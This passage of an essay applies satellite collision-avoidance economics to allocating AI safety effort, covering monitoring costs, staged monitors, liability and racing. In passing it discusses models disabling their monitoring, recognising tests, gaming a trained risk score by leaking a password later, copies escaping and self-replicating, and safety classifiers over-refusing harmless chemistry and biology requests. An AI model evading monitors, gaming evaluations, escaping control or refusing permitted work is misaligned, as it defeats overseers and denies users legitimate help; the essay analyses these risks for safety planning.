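Upper bounds are a poor way to rank failure modes. A failure mode that nobody has tested has an upper bound of 100 per cent, so the least studied dangers would all rank highest, however far-fetched. NASA's analysts found a similar problem with the overlap rule, which required more than seven times as many manoeuvres as Pc did. A developer with limited staff time needs its best estimate of each probability to decide where that time will do the most good.

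An upper bound makes more sense for a single decision about a severe danger, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can require itself to show that the release is safe, as Balch and colleagues would require for satellites, because it has to do so for only a few failure modes. A wrong release would also do far more harm than the loss of one satellite, which weakens the case for NASA's default.

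But tests alone may never provide enough evidence. If stray copies of a model could kill 8 billion people, the threshold in the earlier example was 1 in 200 million. Even if the model had only one opportunity to escape, the developer would need 600 million realistic trials without a failure. The developer would have to rely on a different kind of evidence, such as a demonstration that the model lacks the skills to copy itself, in which case the number of opportunities wouldn't matter. That argument could be flawed too, and it gets harder to make as models become more capable.

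### Paying for a better estimate

The other response is to use some of the safety effort to improve the estimate before committing the rest, as satellite operators do when they ask for more tracking. For AI, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few quick tests, and similarities between prompts, to decide which prompts to test more deeply within a fixed budget.

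An estimate is worth obtaining only if it could change the decision. In the earlier example, the developer put the chance that a model would disable its monitoring at 1 in 10,000. Suppose that figure averages a 10 per cent chance that the true probability is about 9 in 10,000 and a 90 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100,000. Protection takes 60 staff-months and averts about 270 expected deaths in the first case and 3 in the second, or 30 on average. The same staff could avert 24 deaths by working on something else.

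Without more information, the developer should do the work, since it would avert 30 deaths on average, compared with 24 if the staff worked elsewhere. Suppose that a five-month study would reveal which case is true. The developer would then protect the monitoring if the danger were high and move the staff elsewhere if it were low. This would avert about 49 deaths on average, or 47 after subtracting the two that the five staff-months spent on the study could have averted. Doing the study first would therefore save about 17 more lives than starting the work straight away.

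That calculation assumes a perfect study. If the study sometimes passed a dangerous model, the developer would sometimes move its staff away from a serious problem. On these figures, the study is worth doing only if it detects at least about a third of dangerous cases. The detection rate could be well below that if the model recognised the tests. In that case, the developer should skip the study and protect the monitoring.

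A developer may also be able to make its model easier to assess. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that a small test would predict their worst behaviour in a larger one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic user prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the improvement was only about threefold. They warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may not become safer, for example if it learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies for this and found no leaks, but a developer would need a similar check for every score it trained against.

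## Is safety effort used up the way propellant is?

The propellant a satellite burns to avoid one piece of debris can't be used again, and the burn doesn't protect the satellite from the next piece. The operator's action threshold depends on both facts. If the satellite could refuel, the shadow price of a manoeuvre would be lower. If one burn prevented twenty collisions, the operator would count all twenty when deciding whether to make it. AI safety effort consists of computing power, people's time and work that a developer can reuse, which resemble propellant to very different degrees.

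### Costs of every use

Some safeguards use computing power each time anyone uses the model. A safety classifier, for example, is a separate AI model that checks requests and replies for dangerous content. It also sometimes blocks harmless requests. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic it refused.

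The refusals affect some users more than others. The same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26 per cent of those in a much harder science test, so a working chemist is wrongly refused far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce them by using more computing power. Refusal rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on screening biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none.

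The monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 has a compute overhead of roughly 20 per cent, which it limits by working in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), so the company has to supply that computing power itself.

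Human review is much scarcer. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that people read about 50 of them. If each took half an hour, reading 50 would take 25 hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would require about 1,250 full-time reviewers. Sending only the highest-priority cases to people puts the first view into practice, because the number of transcripts they can read determines how suspicious a transcript has to be before anyone looks at it.

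Per-use costs are the closest AI equivalent to burning propellant, because checking one task does nothing to protect the next. Suppose monitoring costs a tenth of a cent per task and halves a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. At 5 million dollars per life, it averts an expected loss of 250 million dollars a year. If the model does a million tasks a year, that is 250 dollars per task, far more than monitoring costs. If the same yearly risk is spread over a trillion tasks, monitoring averts only 0.025 cents of expected loss per task, a quarter of what it costs.

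Monitoring in stages can reverse that result. If a detector that costs a hundredth as much as full monitoring checks every task and sends one in a thousand on for full monitoring, the average cost falls to about 0.0011 cents per task. Monitoring then pays for itself even over a trillion tasks, provided the detector misses few real failures.

A satellite operator can't reduce the propellant a burn uses in this way, or refuel the satellite. A developer buys computing power continually, and a model with more users usually earns more money to pay for it. Safety costs per use are therefore more like a tax on the product than withdrawals from a fixed stock.

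### Staff time

A satellite can keep unused propellant for years. A safety team can't keep an unused month, but it gets another one the month after.

A developer can also postpone work on a failure mode until next month, when the team may have time for it, whereas a conjunction is over within days, whether or not it ends in a collision. The four measures in the earlier staff-month example need 170 staff-months in total, so a team of 20 could complete them all in eight and a half months. For that team, the threshold affects the order of the work more than which dangers are never addressed.

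This holds only while the team keeps up. Suppose each new model brings another 170 staff-months of worthwhile safety work and the team can do 100 before the next model arrives. The backlog grows by 70 staff-months each time, and the team never gets to the lowest-ranked problems. Postponing a fix also leaves people exposed to the problem if the developer releases the model first.

Public accounts give little idea of how much staff time goes to safety. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent about 9.7 billion dollars in 2025. Of that, 4.1 billion went to computing power for research and development, 2.7 billion to running models for customers, and 2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The estimate has no separate figure for safety.

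Staff time renews only if the staff stay. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's research on the safety of future, more general AI. The two leaders of the main team doing this research had resigned in May. A former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the departures had decimated the group. A company can quickly advertise the vacancies, but it can't immediately replace the departing staff's knowledge of its models.

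### Work that can be used again

A training method, a set of tests or a research result remains available after someone uses it. In a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm to test one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and had since made them part of its standard pre-launch tests. It had also published its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, so other developers can use them without repeating the work.

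Some reusable work is becoming cheap to produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine AI agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended problem in safety research. Over a combined 800 hours, and for about 18,000 dollars of computing power, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that defined the problem. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The problem had a measurable score, which much safety work lacks, but if the result carries over to Anthropic's other models, the company can reuse it without paying for the research again.

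Reusable work still becomes less useful over time. OpenAI told the Institute that its newer tests were especially useful where older ones had reached saturation, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish better models from worse ones. Tests also lose value if models learn to recognise them.

A developer can include this wear in the calculation. Suppose a test suite loses a fifth of its usefulness with each new model. Measured in units of its value for the first model, its total value is

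1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/0.2 = 5

The suite's total value is five times its value for the first model, so the developer should accept a threshold one-fifth as high as for a measure that worked only once. If the suite lost half its usefulness with each new model, its total value would be only twice its value for the first.

Satellite operators make investments of this kind too. Software that calculates collision probabilities more accurately improves thousands of decisions, and SpaceX paid to design satellites that can manoeuvre far more often. But once a satellite is in orbit, each avoidance manoeuvre still uses up some of its propellant.

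### Testing the protection instead of the failure mode

Reusing a protection across failure modes changes the rule more than reusing it across models. Suppose a protection takes as much of the safety budget as one manoeuvre takes of a satellite's propellant budget, and the threshold for spending that much is a probability of 1 in 10,000. The protection covers 20 failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and all of them would do the same damage. A developer that compares each failure mode with the threshold separately will drop all 20, because each probability is a tenth of the threshold. Their combined probability is almost exactly 2 in 10,000, twice the threshold, so the protection is well worth the effort.

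The first view's formula gives the right answer once it adds up everything the protection does. With pᵢ, rᵢ and Lᵢ as the probability, the fraction removed and the loss for failure mode i, the developer should adopt the protection if

p₁r₁L₁ + p₂r₂L₂ + … + pₙrₙLₙ ≥ λc

The cost c appears once because the developer pays it once. If the losses and the fractions removed are the same for every failure mode, the developer only has to compare the sum of the probabilities with the old threshold p*. The protection in the example would break even with ten failure modes. If the developer discovered that it worked on only eight of the 20, the probabilities would sum to 0.8 in 10,000, which is below p*, and the protection would not be worth adopting.

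The table compares three protections that cost the same and remove 90 per cent of the risks they cover.

| Protection | Failure modes covered | Probability of each | Combined probability | Decision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix for one specific problem | 1 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | Adopt |
| A monitoring system | 20 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | Adopt |
| A second monitoring system, added to the first | 20 | 0.01 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | Leave out |

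A developer that had the budget for only one of them and ranked failure modes by probability would choose the specific fix, although monitoring prevents a third more expected harm with the same resources. The last row shows that this argument doesn't justify adding safeguards without limit. The first monitoring system has already removed 90 per cent of the risk, so the second can reduce only the remaining 10 per cent. It would reduce even less if it failed in the same situations as the first. Developers therefore have to reassess each protection after adopting another that overlaps with it.

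This test also shows which small risks to add together, a question that troubled supporters of a cut-off. A developer considering a protection should add up the risks that it would reduce. Splitting one failure mode into 100 variants on paper doesn't change the total.

The sum is also likely to be too low, because a general safeguard can work against failures that nobody listed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly replace a model with an earlier version everywhere, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company didn't need to foresee that failure for the mechanism to work. But a developer can't assign a general safeguard a huge value just because unknown dangers exist. Withdrawing a model does nothing about a disaster that is over within minutes, or about copies that someone has already stolen.

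Satellite operators can usually assess conjunctions one at a time because most manoeuvres address one conjunction. But a new tracking radar helps with thousands of conjunctions, so its owner would not decide whether to build it by checking whether any single conjunction had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000.

### What developers spend

The overall budget is also growing, faster than any satellite operator's could. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

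Anthropic chooses how much of its computing power goes to safety. It estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. When it published the figure, Anthropic pointed out that computing power is an incomplete measure, since safety research usually needs less of it than training a leading model does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down.

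In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people (Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024). The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though it was using far less than 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

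OpenAI later said the promise was to safety research in general, which would make the team's own share a poor test of whether the company kept it. One person also told Fortune, according to Quartz, that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year.

The promise covered a share of the computing power "secured to date", which was a fixed amount, like a tank of propellant, in a company whose total was growing fast. If that total tripled every year, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than 2 per cent of the total after one year and about 0.2 per cent after three. A developer that wants safety effort to keep pace with its models has to promise a share of its future computing power, and outsiders have to be able to check that share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing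 work and publish how they divide it. In the paper's illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's computing power if the company doesn't slow down and 20 per cent if it does.

Extra computing power for safety has to come from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take it either from customers or from research on new capabilities. Taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't cause this delay. If finishing the development period would improve customers' service enough, the delay does more harm than reducing their current computing power, so it makes sense to take from customers alone. Otherwise it makes sense to draw on research as well.

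Gan estimates that shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. The starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces the danger are both assumptions, so the results don't predict what any company would achieve. They do illustrate that, for a developer that can move resources around, the shadow price is the value of the service its customers lose or of the research it delays. That price needn't rise simply because a safety department has used up its allocation.

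### How much would be worth spending

The economist Charles I. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the budget should be for a whole society. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The risk that remains after spending x is

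δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before. People should spend on safety until one more dollar of it is worth as much to them as one more dollar of consumption.

Jones starts with a risk of 1 per cent and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a life at 10 million dollars, a standard figure in American policy and about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total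 risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
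| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent was best in 65.1 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 per cent. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't suggest that this was the right amount.

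The runs with no spending show that the model has its own action threshold, a level of risk below which even the first dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety spending. With the other starting values unchanged, Jones's equation puts the threshold at about 1 in 420 over the decade. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on either side of it. Spread evenly to 2100, the AI experts' median is about 0.38 per cent a decade, which would justify spending roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' median is about 0.05 per cent, which would justify no spending. An even spread is a crude assumption, and someone who expected most of the danger in the next ten years would get a higher figure from either forecast.

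The effectiveness of spending matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If spending a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would again be zero.

Responses to the paper have focused on the gap between Jones's figures and actual spending. A column in DT Next puts current spending at 0.03 per cent of what Jones's argument could justify. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), claims a gap of more than a factor of 1,000. The post converts 1 to 8 per cent of American GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, but if 1 per cent is $290 billion, 8 per cent is about $2.3 trillion.

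The claimed gap also depends on what counts as safety spending. If spending were 1,000 times smaller than 290 billion dollars, it would be 290 million. If Anthropic had devoted 6 per cent of its research computing to safety in 2025, as it did in the week it measured in 2026, that computing alone would have cost about 250 million dollars, excluding staff. Including all the developers' own safety work would therefore probably make the gap smaller than the post claims, but still very large. According to the Future of Life Institute survey, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit associated with OpenAI, also plans to invest 25 billion dollars in health and in making society resilient to AI, with at least 1 billion due within a year of March 2026. Even if it spent the whole 25 billion on safety in one year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of GDP.

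### What money can't buy before a release

Jones's model lets people buy safety at the same rate however quickly they spend. In practice, a developer that doubled its safety budget tomorrow would struggle to use the extra money, because experienced researchers are scarce and new ones need time to learn how the company's systems work. Suppose a team of 20 has three months, or 60 staff-months, before a release. The company hires 20 more people, who take two months to recruit and a further month to train, so they contribute nothing before the release. If the existing staff spend a tenth of their time on interviews and training, the team has 54 staff-months left for safety work.

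Senior managers' attention is even harder to expand. Someone with authority over the whole company has to decide whether a warning justifies a delay, and hiring more researchers tends to produce more warnings for the same few people to consider.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that engineering work was a tighter limit than computing power. When the company moved its Astra models into more secure environments, the share of its chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent within a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company could put chips to other uses, but many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to environments that met the new standard, which took substantial engineering work.

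AI may ease the shortage of people. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and Anthropic's 18,000-dollar experiment cost about 22 dollars per agent-hour. People are also scarcer in some fields than in others. When OpenAI offered 2 million dollars in grants for research on AI and mental health, it received more than 1,000 applications. That suggests some areas are short of money rather than people, though it doesn't show how many applicants could do good work, and few would be able to join a team that secures an unreleased model.

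A developer can also make more time by postponing the release, as OpenAI has done. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If so, the obstacle is the cost of delay, which a developer can include in the formula. Suppose a month's delay costs the company $100 million. The team of 20 gains 20 staff-months, so each costs $5 million, compared with the $30,000 it costs to employ someone for a month.

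This difference changes which of the four measures in the earlier example are worth taking. If a life is valued at 5 million dollars, work against biological weapons averts 6.25 million dollars of expected loss per staff-month, which justifies a delay. Protecting the monitoring averts 2.5 million and the other two measures avert less, so those three don't justify a delay, although all four were worth their ordinary staff cost.

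In the last weeks before a release, staff time can be almost as limited as propellant, and a developer may have good reason to leave a known danger alone until it has more people. That reason gets weaker with every release if the company could have hired them in the meantime. An AI developer can reconsider the size of its safety staff each time it plans a model, whereas a satellite's owner chooses the size of the tank only once, before launch.

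## Can the loss be recovered from, and who bears it?

The formula for the action threshold, p* = λc/(rL), describes a decision-maker who bears the whole loss L and then keeps making decisions. A satellite operator fits this description only partly, because a collision also endangers other people's satellites. An AI developer may fit it much less well. The earlier tables counted every death as part of L, but a company that caused 100,000 deaths would not bear most of that loss, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to make decisions.

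### Costs that fall on others

The external cost, E, is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the one who decides. Adding it to the formula gives

p* = λc/(r(L + E))

If E is nine times L, the total loss is 10L and the right threshold is a tenth of the old one. In the propellant example, where L was ten years of service, an external loss of 90 years would lower the threshold from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. An operator that counted only its own satellite would ignore every conjunction with a collision probability between those two levels, although avoiding them would be worthwhile for operators as a group.

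Alfano and colleagues suspect that some operators choose thresholds this way. They write that the long-term sustainability of space "may not be a top consideration for some companies", though it matters a great deal to many, and that thresholds may mainly protect an operator's own spacecraft and services. This is their own judgement, not a result of their survey.

An operator with a large fleet has more reason to account for the debris, because some of it would threaten its own satellites. If E is 9L and the operator owns half of the endangered satellites, its own loss is 5.5L. Self-interest alone would then lower its threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 55,000. This may partly explain SpaceX's unusually strict threshold.

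Operators can also burden each other without a collision. SpaceX reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, its satellites made 13,541 manoeuvres to avoid the ten objects they dodged most often, including 1,809 to avoid a single satellite, Tiantie Keji. Other satellites dodged SpaceX's fewer than 20 times, excluding cases where the two operators had agreed who would move. The company complains that many operators don't share their satellites' predicted paths, or share paths that are physically impossible. SpaceX's own strict threshold doesn't prevent debris from other operators' collisions. The company says it can't keep space sustainable alone and that "no operator, and indeed no country, can do so".

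### Charging for the use of an orbit

Economists usually recommend charging people for the costs they impose on others. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) proposes an annual fee for each satellite in orbit, equal to the cost that one more satellite imposes on everyone else. In the paper's model, the best fee rises from about $14,900 in 2020 to about $235,000 in 2040, or from 0.7 to 11 per cent of average yearly profit per satellite in 2015. The fee would raise the industry's long-run value from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion, mostly by discouraging launches into crowded orbits.

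Removing debris would achieve much less in the model. Even if someone removed half of all debris every year at no cost, the industry would recover at most 9.5 per cent of the value it loses through overcrowding, because companies respond to a safer orbit by launching more satellites. If they will tolerate a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing a satellite, for example, and debris removal lowers the risk below that, they launch more until it is back at 0.1 per cent.

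Rao and colleagues describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also assume that pieces of debris never collide with each other, which probably makes their estimates of the fee and its benefits too low.

A fee on satellites would reduce crowding but would not necessarily make operators manoeuvre more often. In the propellant example, a manoeuvre loses the operator eight hours of service and a collision loses it ten years. The fee reduces the profit from every hour of service in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the threshold. To change the threshold, a regulator would have to charge for the risk itself. If an operator had to pay Pc × E for the collision risk it left in place at each conjunction, it would have a financial reason to use the corrected formula. But it would also have a reason to track objects badly, because poor tracking can lower Pc.

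Liability for damage is another way to make operators count E. The 1972 Liability Convention makes whoever launches a satellite liable for damage it does to another. Rao and colleagues point out that small fragments are hard to trace to their source, and that nobody has seriously tested the treaty at scale.

### A developer that can't pay for the harm

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. For an AI developer, bankruptcy caps L at roughly what the company is worth, and the rest of the harm becomes E.

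Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model might help someone make the biological weapon in the earlier example, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. At $5 million a life, the harm from those deaths would be $500 billion. Protection halves the risk and takes 40 staff-months. If the company has to delay its release to find that time, the work costs $200 million, at $5 million per staff-month.

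| Loss the developer counts | Threshold | Decision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, all it could lose | 1 in 250 | Release on time |
| $200 billion, if insurers also cover $100 billion and price the risk accurately | 1 in 500 | Release on time |
| $500 billion, the whole harm | 1 in 1,250 | Delay and protect |

The cap matters here because delay is expensive. If the developer had staff available at $30,000 a month, the work would cost $1.2 million and would be worthwhile even to a company that counted only its own $100 billion. Limited liability is therefore more likely to distort decisions about delaying a release than decisions about routine safety work.

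The cap also means that a company has no financial reason to distinguish between disasters above a certain size. This company would be ruined by 20,000 deaths, so it would lose no more money from 20 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around the cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. In the example, $400 billion of the harm would go unpaid, so the developer imposes an expected loss of $400 million on others. If the same conduct also had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident, a court could recover that amount on average by adding $8 billion, which the developer could afford, to the damages for the accident. The method fails if the catastrophe comes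 without smaller accidents, and it requires the court to estimate the catastrophe's probability, which developers themselves struggle to do.

Developers can answer that reputation and law already make them bear much of the loss. A serious accident could drive away customers and staff and bring new regulation, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without a court order. The developer's loss from a small accident may even exceed the harm. If an accident killed 100 people and halved the value of a $100 billion company, its owners would lose $50 billion over harm valued at $500 million. But a company can't lose more than its entire value through a bad reputation either. Concern for reputation could therefore make a developer too cautious about embarrassing failures and still not cautious enough about enormous ones.

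The people who run the company would also die in an extinction, which gives them a personal reason to be careful that bankruptcy doesn't. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, and someone who considered only their own life would accept far more danger than someone who considered all 8 billion lives.

### When rivals gain from a delay

Competition raises the cost of acting, which is the other side of the formula. When a developer postpones a release, some of the revenue it gives up goes to rivals. The developer counts that revenue as a loss, but for society it is mostly a transfer.

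In the previous section, a month's delay cost the company $100 million and gave its team 20 staff-months, at $5 million each. If $60 million of this is profit that moves to a rival, society loses only $40 million, or $2 million per staff-month. Protecting the model's monitoring averted $2.5 million of expected loss per staff-month, so the delay would be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

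That calculation assumes the rival adds no risk. If customers move to a less careful company, the delay could add to the danger. In the example, the month's delay averts $50 million of harm and costs society $40 million, a net gain of $10 million, so it stops being worthwhile if the move adds more than two expected deaths. A terrorist whom one model refuses can also try another, which lowers r, the fraction of the risk that one company's safeguards remove. Developers avoid both problems if they act together, much as protecting low orbits takes more operators than SpaceX.

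In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can cut safety precautions to finish a powerful AI system first. A disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut precautions to catch up. Regulators who want developers to disclose more would therefore do better to ask about safeguards than about progress. But the model assumes that the first system is decisive, and a company that expects to compete for years has more to lose from an early accident.

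### Debris that makes more debris

An operator can replace a lost satellite, which raises the operator's threshold for acting. If a replacement could take over within two years, the loss in the propellant example would fall from ten years of service to two, plus the price of the replacement. If we ignore that price, the threshold would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 4.8 in 10,000. Damage to the orbit may be much harder to repair.

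Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, estimate that a 0.6-kilogram fragment can break up a 750-kilogram satellite. From six real collisions and ground tests, they conclude that one such breakup typically produces about 112 fragments large enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. Drag from the upper atmosphere gradually removes the fragments, so the debris multiplies only if they hit something first.

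Let R be the average number of further breakups that the fragments from one breakup cause before they re-enter. The first breakup leads to R more, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With 112 dangerous fragments per breakup, R stays below 1 only if each fragment has a chance below about 0.9 per cent of destroying something before re-entering the atmosphere. In Lewis and Kessler's model, R equals the number of intact objects in orbit divided by a critical number, which is lower at altitudes where the air is thinner. The model assumes operators keep replacing the satellites they lose.

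The table shows how R affects the external cost, assuming the first breakup destroys the operator's own satellite and each later one destroys someone else's satellite of equal value.

| R | Total breakups | External cost | Threshold, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | L | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9L | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99L | 1 in 1 million |

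These external costs are probably overestimated, since some of the later breakups would destroy dead satellites and old rocket stages, and many would happen decades from now. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, but the cost of each collision is still finite because other collisions would keep the debris growing anyway, so preventing one would mostly delay the growth.

### Whether the growth has begun

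Lewis and Kessler compared their model with the objects in orbit in March 2025. Between about 520 and 1,000 kilometres, the number of intact objects was at or above the threshold at which debris grows without limit. From 420 kilometres upwards, it was above a lower threshold, at which random collisions increase the debris to a new stable amount.

Lewis and Kessler left avoidance manoeuvres out of the model, arguing that their benefit was too uncertain, partly because satellites can't dodge fragments too small to track. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) now thinks this omission probably made the earlier result too pessimistic. He adds manoeuvres to the model and examines 16 planned or existing constellations, each as if its orbit were otherwise empty. Nine could still exceed a critical size, and six of those could exceed the higher threshold, above which debris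 grows without limit. The number of satellites alone is a poor guide to which constellations exceed these limits, since Eutelsat Next, with 528 satellites, exceeds the lower one, while a planned Starlink system of 15,000 exceeds neither. Lewis warns that regulators usually assess the risk from a single satellite and treat its risk of colliding with large objects as zero while it can manoeuvre.

ESA (2026) reports that most debris still comes from explosions and other breakups not caused by collisions. If current trends continue, ESA expects that a cascade of collisions could develop over the next centuries. It also expects debris in low orbits to increase even if nobody launches anything again. These projections suggest that parts of low orbit already hold enough objects for debris to increase slowly, but nobody has observed a runaway cascade.

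There may be no sharp threshold for a runaway chain of collisions. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) shows mathematically that random fluctuations in collisions can start one, so no fixed number of objects determines when it begins. A few unlucky collisions could be enough, even in an orbit that would be stable on average.

Operators also depend more on manoeuvring than they used to. Thiele (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculates that if all avoidance stopped, for instance during a severe solar storm, a catastrophic collision would be likely within about 5.5 days, compared with 164 days in 2018. These figures measure how quickly a failure of avoidance would matter, but they provide little evidence about whether a runaway chain of collisions is under way.

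The damage lasts longer at higher altitudes. All 285 catalogued fragments from a 1985 weapons test at 525 kilometres re-entered within about 15 years, but many fragments from a similar test at 860 kilometres in 2007 will stay in orbit for decades or centuries. ESA (2025) considers active debris removal necessary to stop the chain reaction from making some orbits unusable. Reversing the loss is therefore possible, but extremely slow and expensive.

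The same arithmetic could apply to copies of an AI model that spread beyond its developer's control. If each copy made half a new one on average before someone shut it down, one escape would lead to two copies in total, including the first. If each made more than one, the number could keep growing. Debris takes decades to multiply, which gives people time to remove it, whereas software can copy itself in minutes. But each copy needs a computer to run on, and the computer's owner can switch it off.

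### Losses that end all later choices

Most AI disasters would leave people able to respond. After an attack on a power grid that killed 1,000 people, engineers could restore power, and developers and governments could tighten their safeguards. After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, nobody could correct the mistake. The loss L for an irreversible disaster of this kind has to include the value of everything people could otherwise have chosen to do.

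Suppose a new kind of AI system has an even chance of being safe. Releasing it would gain 100 units of value if it is safe and lose 300 if it is not. If people had to decide with what they know today, a release would lose 100 units on average, so they should never release it and the system would be worth nothing. Now suppose that research will show next year whether it is safe. People can then wait and release it only if it is safe, which makes the system worth 50 units on average.

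A disaster this year that ended all later choices would destroy those 50 units as well as everything people already have. An analyst who valued the future using only today's knowledge would leave out the 50 units and so set the threshold too high. The error is larger when people have more left to learn, which is often the case with a new technology.

This argument holds even if the loss is limited and only people alive today count, since they also benefit from later choices. It doesn't always favour delay, because if an AI system could prevent another irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, waiting for more research could also end all later choices.

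### Catastrophes that change each other's value

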